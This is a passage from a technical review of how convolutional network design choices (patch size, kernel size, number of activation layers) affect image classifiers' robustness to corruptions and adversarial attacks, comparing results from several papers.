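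Every network was trained with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe, which uses AdamW, RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. The recipe also includes random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle of the image; repeated augmentation, which puts several distorted copies of an image into one batch; and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen blocks during training.

The new blocks do better than ResNet-50 on clean and corrupted images. The comparison with DeiT-S is more informative because the four new networks match it in both size and clean accuracy, while each of Bai and colleagues' ResNets matched it in only one. The new networks use nearly the same computation as DeiT-S and come within 0.2 points of its clean accuracy, but their corruption error is 4.9 to 7.3 points higher, so neither size nor clean accuracy can account for the gap.

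### Patches of 4, 8 and 16 pixels

Wang and colleagues then replaced the ResNet stem with a patchify stem of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. The table gives the corruption error in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Block | ResNet stem | P4 | P8 | P16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW | 50.1 (79.7) | 51.2 (79.6) | 47.6 (79.9) | 44.3 (78.5) |
| Inverted | 47.7 (80.0) | 48.8 (80.2) | 45.4 (79.8) | 42.5 (77.9) |
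| Up-Inverted | 47.9 (79.7) | 48.9 (80.0) | 46.3 (79.8) | 43.9 (77.9) |
| Down-Inverted | 49.0 (79.6) | 48.6 (79.8) | 46.2 (79.6) | 43.8 (78.0) |

The P16 stem lowers corruption error by 4.0 to 5.8 points and clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points. It brings the Inverted network level with DeiT-S and the other three networks within 1.5 points of DeiT-S. P8 achieves roughly half the reduction in corruption error, 1.6 to 2.8 points, and changes clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so nearly all the loss in clean accuracy comes from the step from P8 to P16.

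Clean accuracy falls while accuracy on corrupted images rises, so the gain can't be a side effect of better classification. On the straight line between Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, each additional point of clean accuracy goes with about 2.1 points less corruption error. The 1.2 points of clean accuracy that ResNet-DW loses with P16 should raise its corruption error by about 2.6 points. The error instead falls by 5.8 points, so effective robustness rises by about 8.4 points. Two networks are a weak basis for a trend, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that it exceeds the raw gain.

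P4, the stem of ConvNeXt, raises corruption error by 1.0 to 1.1 points in three of the four blocks and lowers it by 0.4 in the other. It also lowers accuracy on ImageNet-R in all four. Wang and colleagues conclude that, for patch size, "the larger the better", but a small patchify stem is no better than the stem it replaces. ConvNeXt-T still has a corruption error of 41.6, lower than that of any P16 network in the table. ConvNeXt's robustness probably comes from other parts of its design or from its training recipe.

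These results come from single training runs, since Wang and colleagues repeated only their final, combined networks. The P16 effect is far larger than the standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points between those repeated runs. The P4 effect is close to that standard deviation and is credible only because the results for three blocks agree. The Inverted network with P16 is reported twice, with an error of 42.5 and clean accuracy of 77.9% in the main table, and 42.9 and 78.1% in an appendix table, so the two rows probably come from separate runs. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about P16.

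### Patch width and early downsampling

A larger patch also changes the rest of the network. With a ResNet or P4 stem, the four stages work on grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions per side. A P8 stem shrinks the image to 28 positions per side, so Wang and colleagues removed the downsampling at the start of the second stage, giving grids of 28, 28, 14 and 7. With a P16 stem, they removed it from the third stage too, giving grids of 14, 14, 14 and 7.

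The blocks added to keep compute constant also make a P16 network deeper than the original, and the network does almost all its computation on the same 14×14 grid as a ViT. The lower corruption error could come from the coarse grid or the extra depth and have little to do with patches.

Wang and colleagues' test of a convolutional stem helps to separate these explanations. The stem stacks four 3×3 convolutions, each with stride 2, which reduce the image from 224 pixels per side to 112, 56, 28 and then 14. It has the same total stride as P16, so the later stages have the same grids. But its windows overlap, and each output depends on a region 31 pixels wide, compared with 16 for P16.

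| Block | Error with ResNet stem (%) | Error with convolutional stem (%) | Error with P16 (%) | Clean accuracy with convolutional stem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW | 50.1 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 79.6 |
| Inverted | 47.7 | 46.2 | 42.9 | 79.9 |
| Up-Inverted | 47.9 | 48.4 | 43.9 | 79.1 |
| Down-Inverted | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.8 | 79.3 |

Errors with the convolutional stem range from 46.2 to 49.0, which is 1.5 to 1.7 points lower than with the ResNet stem for two blocks and the same or slightly higher for the other two. The mean error over the four blocks is 48.7 with the ResNet stem, 48.0 with the convolutional stem and 43.7 with P16. Early downsampling therefore accounts for less than one point of the five-point gain from the ResNet stem to P16.

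The gain doesn't come from avoiding overlap either, since the P4 stem has no overlap and a mean error of 49.4. The benefit appears only when a single linear layer processes a large patch. Wang and colleagues don't isolate which property of that layer is responsible. The convolutional stem applies several layers to fine detail before the image reaches the coarse grid, so noise passes through more processing. A single 16×16 filter combines 256 positions before any activation function, which may let some of the noise cancel out.

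The result is different on Stylized-ImageNet. The convolutional stem raises accuracy from 10.6–12.9% to 16.2–16.9%, and P16 raises it to 16.2–17.4%. Almost all of the gain on altered textures thus comes with the coarser grid and added depth, whichever stem produces them. Wang and colleagues describe the convolutional stem as less helpful for robustness in general, which is true of corrupted images but hardly of this test set.

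### Convolutional stems in a small transformer

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that low-level features such as edges make the network more robust. They started from DeiT-Ti, a small version of DeiT with 5.7 million weights, and replaced its 16-pixel patchify stem with either a convolutional stem or a tokens-to-token stem, which builds the patches using self-attention between neighbouring pixels. Both replacements extract low-level features.

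The main text supports this with accuracy under FGSM, an adversarial attack that changes every pixel once, in the direction that increases the network's loss. The ImageNet-C results are in the appendix and are mCE values, so they can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' errors. PGD, the attack in the last column, takes several smaller steps and is stronger than FGSM.

| Stem of DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
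|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patchify | 72.2 | 71.1 | 22.3 | 6.2 |
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 69.2 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Tokens-to-token | 74.9 | 69.6 | 25.4 | 4.7 |

The convolutional stem lowers mCE by 1.9, or about 1.5 points of plain average error. In Wang and colleagues' ResNets, however, the convolutional stem is 3.3 to 5.2 points worse than P16.

The results disagree less after accounting for clean accuracy. DeiT-S is 7.7 points more accurate than DeiT-Ti on clean images, and its mCE of 54.6 is 16.5 lower, a drop of about 2.1 points of mCE per point of clean accuracy. At this rate, the convolutional stem's extra 1.4 points of clean accuracy should lower mCE by about 3.0, and tokens-to-token's extra 2.7 points should lower it by about 5.8. The actual reductions are 1.9 and 1.5. Both stems improve DeiT-Ti's clean accuracy, but neither improves its effective robustness on this rough measure.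 Wang and colleagues' convolutional stem likewise gives better clean accuracy than P16 but less protection against corruption.

The size of the network may explain the remaining disagreement. DeiT-Ti misclassifies more than a quarter of clean images, so better features of any kind probably help it on corrupted images too. Neither study tried the other's base network, and testing DeiT-S with a convolutional stem on ImageNet-C would do more to resolve the disagreement than either study. Mao and colleagues provide further evidence for coarse grids, since moving two of DeiT-Ti's twelve blocks to a finer 28×28 grid raised mCE from 71.1 to 76.4 even though clean accuracy improved.

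### Adversarially trained networks

The evidence for convolutional stems is clearer in research on adversarial attacks. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained variants of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. They kept each network near 26 million weights and measured its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack that can change each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels.

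Peng and colleagues' best practical stem keeps ResNet-50's 7×7 convolution with stride 2 but removes the max pooling. They call the design postponed downsampling because the first block of the first stage does the remaining downsampling. They compared it with patchify stems and with 4-pixel filters whose stride was less than 4 pixels, so neighbouring windows overlapped.

| Stem | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
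|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05 | 30.59 |
| 4-pixel window, stride 4 (P4) | 55.40 | 31.68 |
| 2-pixel window, stride 2 (P2) | 56.38 | 31.91 |
| 4-pixel window, stride 3 | 55.75 | 32.41 |
| 4-pixel window, stride 2 | 56.58 | 32.83 |
| 4-pixel window, stride 1 | 56.72 | 33.20 |
| Postponed downsampling | 57.08 | 33.08 |

P4 beats the original ResNet stem by 1.1 points but trails postponed downsampling by 1.4. Peng and colleagues attribute the latter gap to the convolutional stem's smaller stride and overlapping windows. Reducing the patch from 4 pixels to 2 without overlap adds only 0.2 points, while widening the 2-pixel window to 4 at the same stride, which creates the overlap, adds another 0.9. Overlap therefore seems to matter more than stride, though a wider window also gives each output more of the image. Peng and colleagues hold the number of weights constant but not the amount of computation,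 so some of the gain from smaller strides may come from the extra computation on a finer grid.

An earlier paper by the same team, *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), also found that a P4 stem helps slightly, a P2 stem helps more, and postponed downsampling helps most. The PGD accuracy for postponed downsampling is 33.08% in both papers, which suggests that they share training runs and that the second paper is not an independent replication. In *RobArch*, networks with a 3×3 or 5×5 stem kernel instead of the 7×7 learned to resist only the single-step attack used in training and had no robustness against PGD.

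Singh, Croce and Hein provided independent support for convolutional stems in 2023. Replacing the patchify stems of ConvNeXt and ViT with convolutional ones gave higher accuracy under attack after adversarial training. The change helped even more against types of attack not used in training. The patchify stem that did worse in ViT used 16-pixel patches, like the one that did best on ImageNet-C in Wang and colleagues' ResNets.

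The reversal between the two kinds of robustness is narrower than it may seem. Peng and colleagues did not test patches larger than 4 pixels. At that size, the patchify stem does better than the ResNet stem under adversarial attack but slightly worse on corrupted images in three of Wang and colleagues' four blocks. Only the ViT results directly compare 16-pixel patches with a convolutional stem under attack, and those networks contain attention, unlike Wang and colleagues' networks.

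There is still a good reason to expect large patches to help more against random noise than against an attack. A patchify stem computes weighted sums of the pixels in a patch. If $w$ is the vector of weights, independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel and an attack that can change every pixel by at most $\epsilon$ affect a sum as follows:

$$\text{standard deviation from noise}=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\qquad\qquad \text{largest shift from an attack}=\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

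If a filter averages the 256 pixels of a 16×16 patch in one colour channel, the standard deviation of the noise shrinks from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/16$, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. An attacker, however, can push all the pixels in the same direction and shift the average by the full $\epsilon$. A larger patch reduces the noise further but does not reduce the effect of this attack. Learned filters are not plain averages, but the same difference applies whenever a filter spreads its weights over many pixels. Theorists have also proved that large patches filter noise in simplified stems.

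Noise filtering cannot fully explain Wang and colleagues' result. P16 lowers the average error on ImageNet-C by about five points, but only three of the 15 corruptions are noise. If the entire gain came from noise, the error on those three would have to fall by about 25 points each. Wang and colleagues don't report errors for individual corruptions, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from blur, weather and digital corruptions.

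Small strides may improve accuracy under attack mainly by helping the networks fit the data. These adversarially trained networks reach only about 55% to 57% clean accuracy, and both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rise as the stride of the 4-pixel window falls from 4 to 1. The networks seem to need extra detail and computation more than protection from noise. Wang and colleagues' ResNets, with about 80% clean accuracy, have more to gain from a stem that discards unreliable detail.

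### Patches down to a single pixel

Larger patches also reduce clean accuracy in networks very different from ResNets. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the patch size step by step from 16 pixels to one. Because the compute for self-attention grows with the square of the number of patches, the paper used Adventurer for the longest sequences. This network has the same overall layout as ViT but mixes tokens with Mamba, whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of patches. The table gives the results for Adventurer-Base on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with the estimated training cost of one epoch on an A100 graphics processor.

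| Patch size (pixels) | Number of patches | Clean accuracy, Adventurer-Base (%) | GPU hours, Adventurer-Base | GPU hours, DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 82.6 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 784 | 83.9 | 1.76 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 84.3 | 6.86 | 9.79 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 84.5 | 27.45 | 80.06 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 84.6 | 115.08 | 967.99 |

Accuracy keeps rising as patches shrink to single pixels, but most of the gain comes from reducing them from 16 pixels to 8. This adds 1.3 points for Adventurer-Base and 1.7 for DeiT-B, which goes from 81.8% to 83.5%. Both models need about four times as much computation or more with the smaller patches. The convolutional ResNets gain a similar 1.4 to 1.9 points, even though their computation is the same at both sizes.

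Wang, Yu and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from more tokens or more detail. They kept 16-pixel patches and interpolated between the resulting tokens, which makes the sequence longer without adding information. Quadrupling the sequence length of Adventurer-Base this way raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while using real 8-pixel patches raised it by 1.3 points. Larger patches therefore discard detail that the network could use on clean images.

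These experiments did not include corrupted images, so they don't establish whether the smallest patches raise corruption error. Wang and colleagues' ResNets suggest that they might, since their corruption error is lowest with the stem that gives the worst clean accuracy. But the transformer and Adventurer also do far more computation with smaller patches, and a better classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images too. These effects would change corruption error in opposite directions, and only a test on ImageNet-C could show which is stronger. Pretrained ViTs with different patch sizes provide some indirect evidence.

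### Splitting patches where the image needs detail

A recent alternative varies the patch size within an image, using large patches for plain regions such as sky and small patches for detailed ones. *Learning Hierarchical Patch Splitting Policies for Faster Vision Transformers* (Gupta, Dandurand and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, SPLIT, mainly to make ViTs faster. Noise is a problem for this approach because it makes plain regions look detailed, so a method that judges detail from the pixels may use small patches everywhere.

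SPLIT first divides the image into coarse patches. A small decision network compares each coarse patch with the four finer ones inside it and estimates the probability that splitting is worthwhile. If this exceeds one half, the four fine patches replace the coarse one. Gradients can't pass through this yes-or-no choice, so Gupta and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries several ways of splitting an image and learns from how well they work. The training loss combines the classifier's error with the share of tokens used, and the weight on token use rises whenever the network exceeds its token budget.

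One study compared SPLIT with APT, an earlier method that splits a patch when its entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are, exceeds a threshold. It measured ViT-L's accuracy with each method on ImageNet test images of 336 by 336 pixels with increasing levels of Gaussian noise. The token share is the number of patches used, as a percentage of the number there would be if every coarse patch were split.

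| Standard deviation of noise | SPLIT accuracy (%) | SPLIT token share (%) | APT accuracy (%) | APT token share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.7 | 53 | 87.5 | 53 |
| 0.05 | 86.5 | 53 | 86.7 | 62 |
| 0.10 | 84.9 | 54 | 85.3 | 75 |
| 0.15 | 83.0 | 56 | 82.8 | 92 |
| 0.20 | 80.1 | 59 | 79.3 | 95 |

Noise raises the entropy of every patch, so APT's token share climbs from 53% to 95%, while SPLIT's rises only to 59%. Their accuracies differ less. APT is slightly more accurate under weak noise, where it also uses more patches, and SPLIT is 0.8 points more accurate under the strongest noise, where it uses far fewer. Learning where to split therefore mainly preserves the network's speed under noise and helps its accuracy only a little.

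At the strongest noise, APT also uses small patches almost everywhere and gains nothing from them. This is consistent with the lower corruption error of large patches in ResNets, but it is weak evidence. Each network had adapted during training to its method's usual mix of patch sizes, and Gupta and colleagues note that a network performs below its best when that mix changes. APT may therefore lose accuracy at 95% because the mix is unfamiliar, even if small patches are not themselves worse in noise.

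The noise experiment also lacks an ordinary ViT with a fixed patch size. Gupta and colleagues include one in their tests on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. With 74% to 90% of the tokens, SPLIT's accuracy stays within 0.13 points of the fixed-patch network on all four, so using coarse patches in part of the image makes little difference to accuracy on these datasets.

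## Ablations of kernel size and receptive field

The patch size sets how many pixels a network combines in its first layer. After that, the token mixer determines how far information travels across the grid. The wider reach of self-attention could explain part of the transformers' lower corruption error, and a convolutional network can extend its own reach with larger kernels.

### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

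A unit's theoretical receptive field is the region of the image that can affect its output. Each k×k convolution with stride 1 widens it by k−1 pixels, so n such layers have a theoretical field n(k−1)+1 pixels wide. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effective receptive field, the region where a pixel's influence on the output is not negligible, is much smaller. They measured this influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to the pixel.

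Central pixels have the most influence because they can reach the unit along many paths through the layers, while a pixel at the edge has very few. Suppose that all the weights are equal and that there are no activation functions. Counting paths is then like counting the ways in which n random steps, each of at most (k−1)/2 pixels, can add up to a given distance. With many layers the counts approach a Gaussian bell curve, whose standard deviation is

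$$\sigma_{\text{field}}=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The effective receptive field widens almost in proportion to the kernel size but only with the square root of the number of layers. For example, 21 layers of 3×3 kernels and a single layer with a 13×13 kernel both have an effective field with a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels, although the theoretical field is 43 pixels wide for the stack and 13 for the single layer.

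Luo and colleagues extended the result to random weights and, under some simplifying assumptions, to ReLU. In simulated networks, the effective field grew with the number of layers to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Residual connections make the effective field smaller, while strided convolutions and dilated ones (which leave gaps between the weights) make it larger. Training also widens it. In a ResNet that labels the pixels of street scenes, the effective field grew from about 100 pixels wide to almost 150, while the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide.

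### The cost of a larger kernel

Large kernels add relatively few weights when the convolutions are depthwise. At 96 channels, going from 3×3 to 13×13 raises the number of weights from 864 to 16,224. In the first stage of the Up-Inverted network from the stem experiments, the two 1×1 convolutions in each block together have 73,728 weights, so even the 13×13 depthwise kernel accounts for only 18% of the block's weights.

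Wang and colleagues found that enlarging the kernel adds only about 0.3 billion operations to a network of about 4.6 billion. In three of the four blocks, the larger kernels need only slightly more computation than the 3×3 baseline. The increase is greater in the Inverted block, which applies the depthwise kernel after widening the channels fourfold. A 13×13 kernel there has 64,896 weights, nearly half the block's total.

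### Kernels from 5×5 to 13×13 in ResNets

Wang and colleagues trained their four ResNets with depthwise kernel sizes of 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, using the same 300-epoch recipe as for the stems. Corruption error fell as the kernels grew, then levelled off. They recommend 7×7 or even 11×11 kernels. In networks that already have a P16 stem, the larger kernel lowered the error by only a further 0.1 to 1.8 points.

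The improvement levelled off well before the convolutions in most blocks had the reach of self-attention, so complete coverage of the image can't be the whole reason it stopped. A 13×13 kernel connects every position to every other on the last stage's 7×7 grid, but most blocks work on the third stage's 14×14 grid, where that would take a 27×27 kernel.

Large kernels can also be hard to train. The Inverted network trained unstably with 11×11 kernels, so Wang and colleagues used 7×7 for it in their combined networks, which have a P16 stem, large kernels and fewer activation and normalization layers. They later repaired the problem with structural re-parameterization. During training, a small kernel $W_S$ runs alongside the large kernel $W_L$ and the block adds their outputs. Convolution is linear, so after training the two merge into one kernel:

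$$W_L * x + W_S * x = \big(W_L+\text{pad}(W_S)\big) * x$$

Here $*$ is convolution and $\text{pad}$ surrounds the small kernel with zeros to match the size of the large one. The final network therefore needs no extra computation. The small branch makes local detail easier to learn during training, and the merged kernel keeps its full receptive field.

The table shows the corruption error of the combined networks at the scale of DeiT-S and of DeiT-B.

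| Block | DeiT-S scale, plain (%) | DeiT-S scale, re-parameterized (%) | DeiT-B scale, plain (%) | DeiT-B scale, re-parameterized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW | 42.3 | 41.1 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Inverted | 42.1 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 35.4 |
| Up-Inverted | 40.9 | 41.4 | 35.1 | 34.5 |
| Down-Inverted | 41.6 | 38.1 | 35.6 | 34.9 |

Re-parameterization made it possible to train the Inverted network with 11×11 kernels, but its error barely changed. The DW network's 1.2-point gain is doubtful. The plain version averaged 41.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the re-parameterized run is only one standard deviation better than that average. Down-Inverted gained 3.5 points, far more than the variation between runs, but only 0.7 at the larger scale.

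### RepLKNet and 31×31 kernels

RepLKNet, a convolutional network from 2022, has depthwise kernels of up to 31×31. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the base version, RepLKNet-31B, with ViT, BiT and ResNet-50 on six test sets: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-O (images of unknown classes), ImageNet-P (sequences of slightly changing images) and ImageNet-9 (objects on swapped backgrounds). RepLKNet-31B came first or close to first on all six.

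On ImageNet-C, Chen and colleagues report an mCE of 36.5 for RepLKNet-31B, 45.5 for ViT-L/16, 58.3 for a BiT and 76.7 for ResNet-50. They also report plain accuracy on 19 corruptions (the usual 15 and the four meant for tuning) at the highest severity only. In this second measure, RepLKNet-31B's lead over ViT-L disappears:

| Network | Kernel size | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, severity 5 (%) |
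|---|---|---|---|
| BiT (r152×4) | 3×3 | 85.4 | 39.9 |
| ViT-B | none (attention) | 84.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-L | none (attention) | 85.2 | 49.9 |
| RepLKNet-31B | 31×31 | 85.2 | 49.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7×7 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 7×7 | 86.6 | 56.5 |

The mCE and accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. Multiplying the mCE values by 0.789, as for ConvNeXt-T earlier, gives RepLKNet-31B a lead over ViT-L of about seven points of plain error. But the two networks are equally accurate on clean images, and ViT-L is slightly ahead at severity 5, so RepLKNet-31B would have to be about nine points better on average at severities 1 to 4, which is implausible. The mCE figures may come from different test set-ups. ResNet-50's 76.7 is exactly the value that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for a network trained on ImageNet alone, although Chen and colleagues describe all their networks as pretrained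 on ImageNet-21K. The accuracy figures are safer to rely on, and by that measure ConvNeXt-B, with much smaller kernels, beats RepLKNet-31B by 4.0 points.

The networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K but did not share a full training recipe, and RepLKNet-31B has about 79 million weights while ViT-L has about 305 million. This comparison can show that a convolutional network is competitive with a much larger transformer, but not that its kernel size is the reason.

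Chen and colleagues ran nine further experiments to learn why RepLKNet does well. They blacked out parts of the images, attacked the networks, removed blocks after training, and added noise of different frequencies. They also measured how the weights spread within the kernels and how much the feature maps vary, and they added larger networks and ConvNeXt. The other two experiments changed the kernel size.

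In the first of these, Chen and colleagues replaced every large kernel in RepLKNet-31B with a 3×3 one and kept the augmentation and training schedule. Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 49.2% to 39.1%, below ViT-B. This is the largest effect of kernel size on corrupted images in any of these studies. However, they don't give the clean accuracy of the 3×3 network, so it is unclear how much of the 10.1-point loss comes from the network being a worse classifier in general. The 3×3 network also has fewer weights and does less computation.

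The kernel sweep does report clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet for 120 epochs with five kernel sizes and changed nothing else:

| Kernel size | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 79.4 | 5.20 | 28.87 |
| 7×7 | 80.7 | 7.76 | 29.86 |
| 13×13 | 81.3 | 9.89 | 30.97 |
| 31×31 | 81.4 | 10.20 | 31.34 |
| 51×51 | 81.6 | 10.71 | 31.77 |

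Most of the gain comes before 13×13, much as in the ResNets. Beyond that, accuracy on ImageNet-R still rises by 0.8 points and clean accuracy by 0.3. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that extreme kernels help robustness more than clean accuracy, but differences this small in single runs are weak support. The sweep didn't include ImageNet-C, so it doesn't show how kernel size affects corruption error.

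### A kernel sweep with mCE in VAN

*Large Separable Kernel Attention* (Lau, Po and Rehman, 2023) reports the best-documented sweep on ImageNet-C. Its experiments use the Visual Attention Network (VAN), which has no self-attention despite its name. VAN's large kernel attention (LKA) module passes the features through large depthwise convolutions and a 1×1 convolution, then multiplies the original features by the result.

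LKA builds its large kernel from two smaller ones. For a 23×23 kernel, it uses a 5×5 depthwise convolution followed by a 7×7 one with a dilation of 3, which takes every third position. Together they cover 23 positions per side with 74 weights per channel instead of 529. Lau and colleagues propose large separable kernel attention (LSKA), which splits each of these kernels into a horizontal and a vertical strip, leaving 24 weights per channel. They trained the smallest VAN, which has about 4 million weights, with the same recipe for every kernel size.

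| Design | Kernel size | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKA | 7 | 74.0 | 71.5 | 53.6 |
| LKA | 11 | 74.4 | 69.5 | 51.5 |
| LKA | 23 | 74.7 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| LKA | 35 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 49.8 |
| LSKA | 7 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 53.7 |
| LSKA | 11 | 74.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 |
| LSKA | 23 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 50.6 |
| LSKA | 35 | 74.8 | 68.6 | 49.9 |

Increasing the kernel size from 7 to 35 lowers mCE by 3.3 points with LKA and 3.1 with LSKA, and more than half of that reduction comes from going from 7 to 11. The two designs stay within 0.4 points of each other at every size, so splitting the kernels into strips barely reduces robustness. Computation rises only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.92 billion operations with LKA and from 0.83 to 0.85 with LSKA.

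Clean accuracy also rises, by 1.0 points with LKA and 1.3 with LSKA. Between the Tiny and Small versions of VAN, mCE falls by about 2.0 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. At that rate, higher clean accuracy accounts for 2.0 of the 3.3 points by which LKA lowers mCE and 2.6 of LSKA's 3.1, which leaves a small gain in effective robustness.

Larger kernels help more on ImageNet-C-bar, the test set with less familiar corruptions. Error there falls by 3.8 points in both designs, more than twice what the same comparison between Tiny and Small predicts. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on the particular corruptions in ImageNet-C. But it may not carry over to larger networks. In the Base version of VAN, increasing the kernel size from 23 to 35 with LKA left clean accuracy at 82.8% and ImageNet-C-bar error at 37.5%, and lowered mCE by only 0.8 points.

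Lau and colleagues also tested networks of similar size whose kernels differ much more. SLaK-T has the widest kernels, which are strips of 51×5 and 5×51.

| Network | Kernel size | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 7 | 4.5 | 82.1 | 53.8 |
| RepLKNet-31T | 31 | 5.9 | 82.5 | 53.6 |
| SLaK-T | 51 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 52.7 |
| VAN-Base with LKA | 35 | 5.0 | 82.8 | 50.3 |

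RepLKNet-31T has kernels more than four times as wide as ConvNeXt-T's and practically the same mCE. VAN has a lower mCE than both, but it also has an overlapping stem and multiplies its features by an attention map, so the improvement can't be attributed to kernel size alone.

### Kernel size as a cause, and the effective field as an explanation

The matched sweeps give good evidence that enlarging small kernels lowers corruption error. Wang and colleagues and Lau and colleagues found this in different networks, and in both cases the gains shrank at around 11 positions. There is much weaker evidence that the larger effective receptive field causes the improvement. A larger kernel also has more weights and averages over more positions, which could suppress noise whether or not the network uses distant parts of the image.

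The size of the effective field doesn't correlate closely with error either. In heatmaps by Lau and colleagues, VAN's effective field widened steadily up to a kernel size of about 35, but most of the drop in mCE came between sizes 7 and 11. In the stem experiments, the P16 stem had lower error than the convolutional stem, even though it drew on a region only 16 pixels wide rather than 31. A cleaner test would vary a kernel's dilation, which changes the width of the field but not the number of weights. None of the three robustness studies reports such a test on ImageNet-C.

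Lau and colleagues suggest another explanation, that large kernels lead a network to rely more on shape than on texture. They estimated how many units in the last stage encode each property by comparing the network's responses to pairs of images that share a shape or a texture. With LKA, as kernel size increased from 7 to 35, the share of units encoding shape rose slightly, from 18.9% to 19.5%, and the share encoding texture fell slightly, from 31.3% to 30.1%. ConvNeXt-T has a higher share for shape (19.4%) than RepLKNet-31T (19.0%) despite its smaller 7×7 kernels, so kernel size doesn't reliably predict the balance between shape and texture across networks.

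None of these studies breaks down its kernel results by corruption type. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who added random noise from one narrow frequency band at a time. High-frequency noise varies from pixel to pixel, while low-frequency noise forms broad, smooth blotches. ResNet's accuracy fell most under high-frequency noise and ViT's under low-frequency noise, while RepLKNet-31B lost less than 6 points across most of the range. At one high frequency, RepLKNet-31B lost 5.0 points, ViT-B lost 6.6 and a RepLKNet with 3×3 kernels lost 10.6. This supports a benefit against fine-grained noise, which a wide kernel can average out. Chen and colleagues ran no comparable test for blur, weather or compression.

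## Ablations that remove activation and normalization layers

The third feature that Wang and colleagues took from transformers is the smaller number of activation and normalization layers. A ResNet block has three of each. A transformer block has six linear layers (three for the queries, keys and values, a projection after the attention, and two in the MLP) but only one activation, inside the MLP. Liu and colleagues copied the single activation in ConvNeXt and kept only one normalization layer. The ConvNeXt and transformer blocks are less alike than these counts suggest, because self-attention is itself nonlinear, since it multiplies the values by weights that depend on the image.

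Wang and colleagues removed two of the three activations from every block of the four depthwise ResNets from their stem and kernel experiments, trying each position for the remaining one. They then did the same with batch normalization. Neither change noticeably alters the amount of computation, so they did not have to add blocks to compensate, as they had with larger patches.

### One activation per block

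The table shows corruption error in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets, for three of the four networks. The activation is ReLU.

| Block | Convolution that widens the channels | All three activations | Only after the 1st convolution | Only after the 2nd | Only after the 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW | 3rd | 50.1 (79.7) | 58.6 (74.8) | 60.5 (73.2) | 50.5 (79.4) |
| Inverted | 1st | 47.7 (80.0) | 46.4 (80.7) | 48.5 (80.3) | 59.5 (72.5) |
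| Up-Inverted | 2nd | 47.9 (79.7) | 65.0 (67.8) | 47.3 (80.1) | 64.4 (68.7) |

In the fourth network, Down-Inverted, the first convolution increases the number of channels, and keeping only the activation after it lowers the error from 49.0 to 46.6. With the best position in each network, the error changes by between +0.4 and −2.4 points, an average drop of about one point. In the five worst cases in the table, the error rises by 8.5 to 17.1 points and clean accuracy falls by 4.9 to 11.9 points.

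Averaged over the three positions, removing activations raises the error in every network in the table, by 3.8 points for Inverted, 6.4 for DW and 11.0 for Up-Inverted. Removing activations helps only if the right one is kept, and Wang and colleagues found by experiment that this is the one after the convolution that increases the number of channels.

The Up-Inverted block shows most clearly why. It applies the depthwise convolution first, then a 1×1 convolution $W_1$ that widens the channels fourfold, then another, $W_2$, that narrows them again. If no activation separates the two, only a batch normalization stands between them, and at test time this just multiplies by a fixed scale $D$ and adds a fixed shift $b$:

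$$W_2\,(D\,W_1x+b)=(W_2DW_1)\,x+W_2b$$

Without an activation between them, the two convolutions are equivalent to a single convolution that does not increase the number of channels. In the first stage, their 73,728 weights can then compute only what a single layer with 9,216 weights can. Removing the activation raises the error to about 65%.

Layer width probably matters too. In a narrow layer, the network may have no other copy of the information that ReLU discards, whereas a layer four times as wide can spread that information over several channels, some of which stay positive. The 2018 MobileNetV2 paper, which popularized the inverted block, gives a similar reason for leaving activations out of narrow layers.

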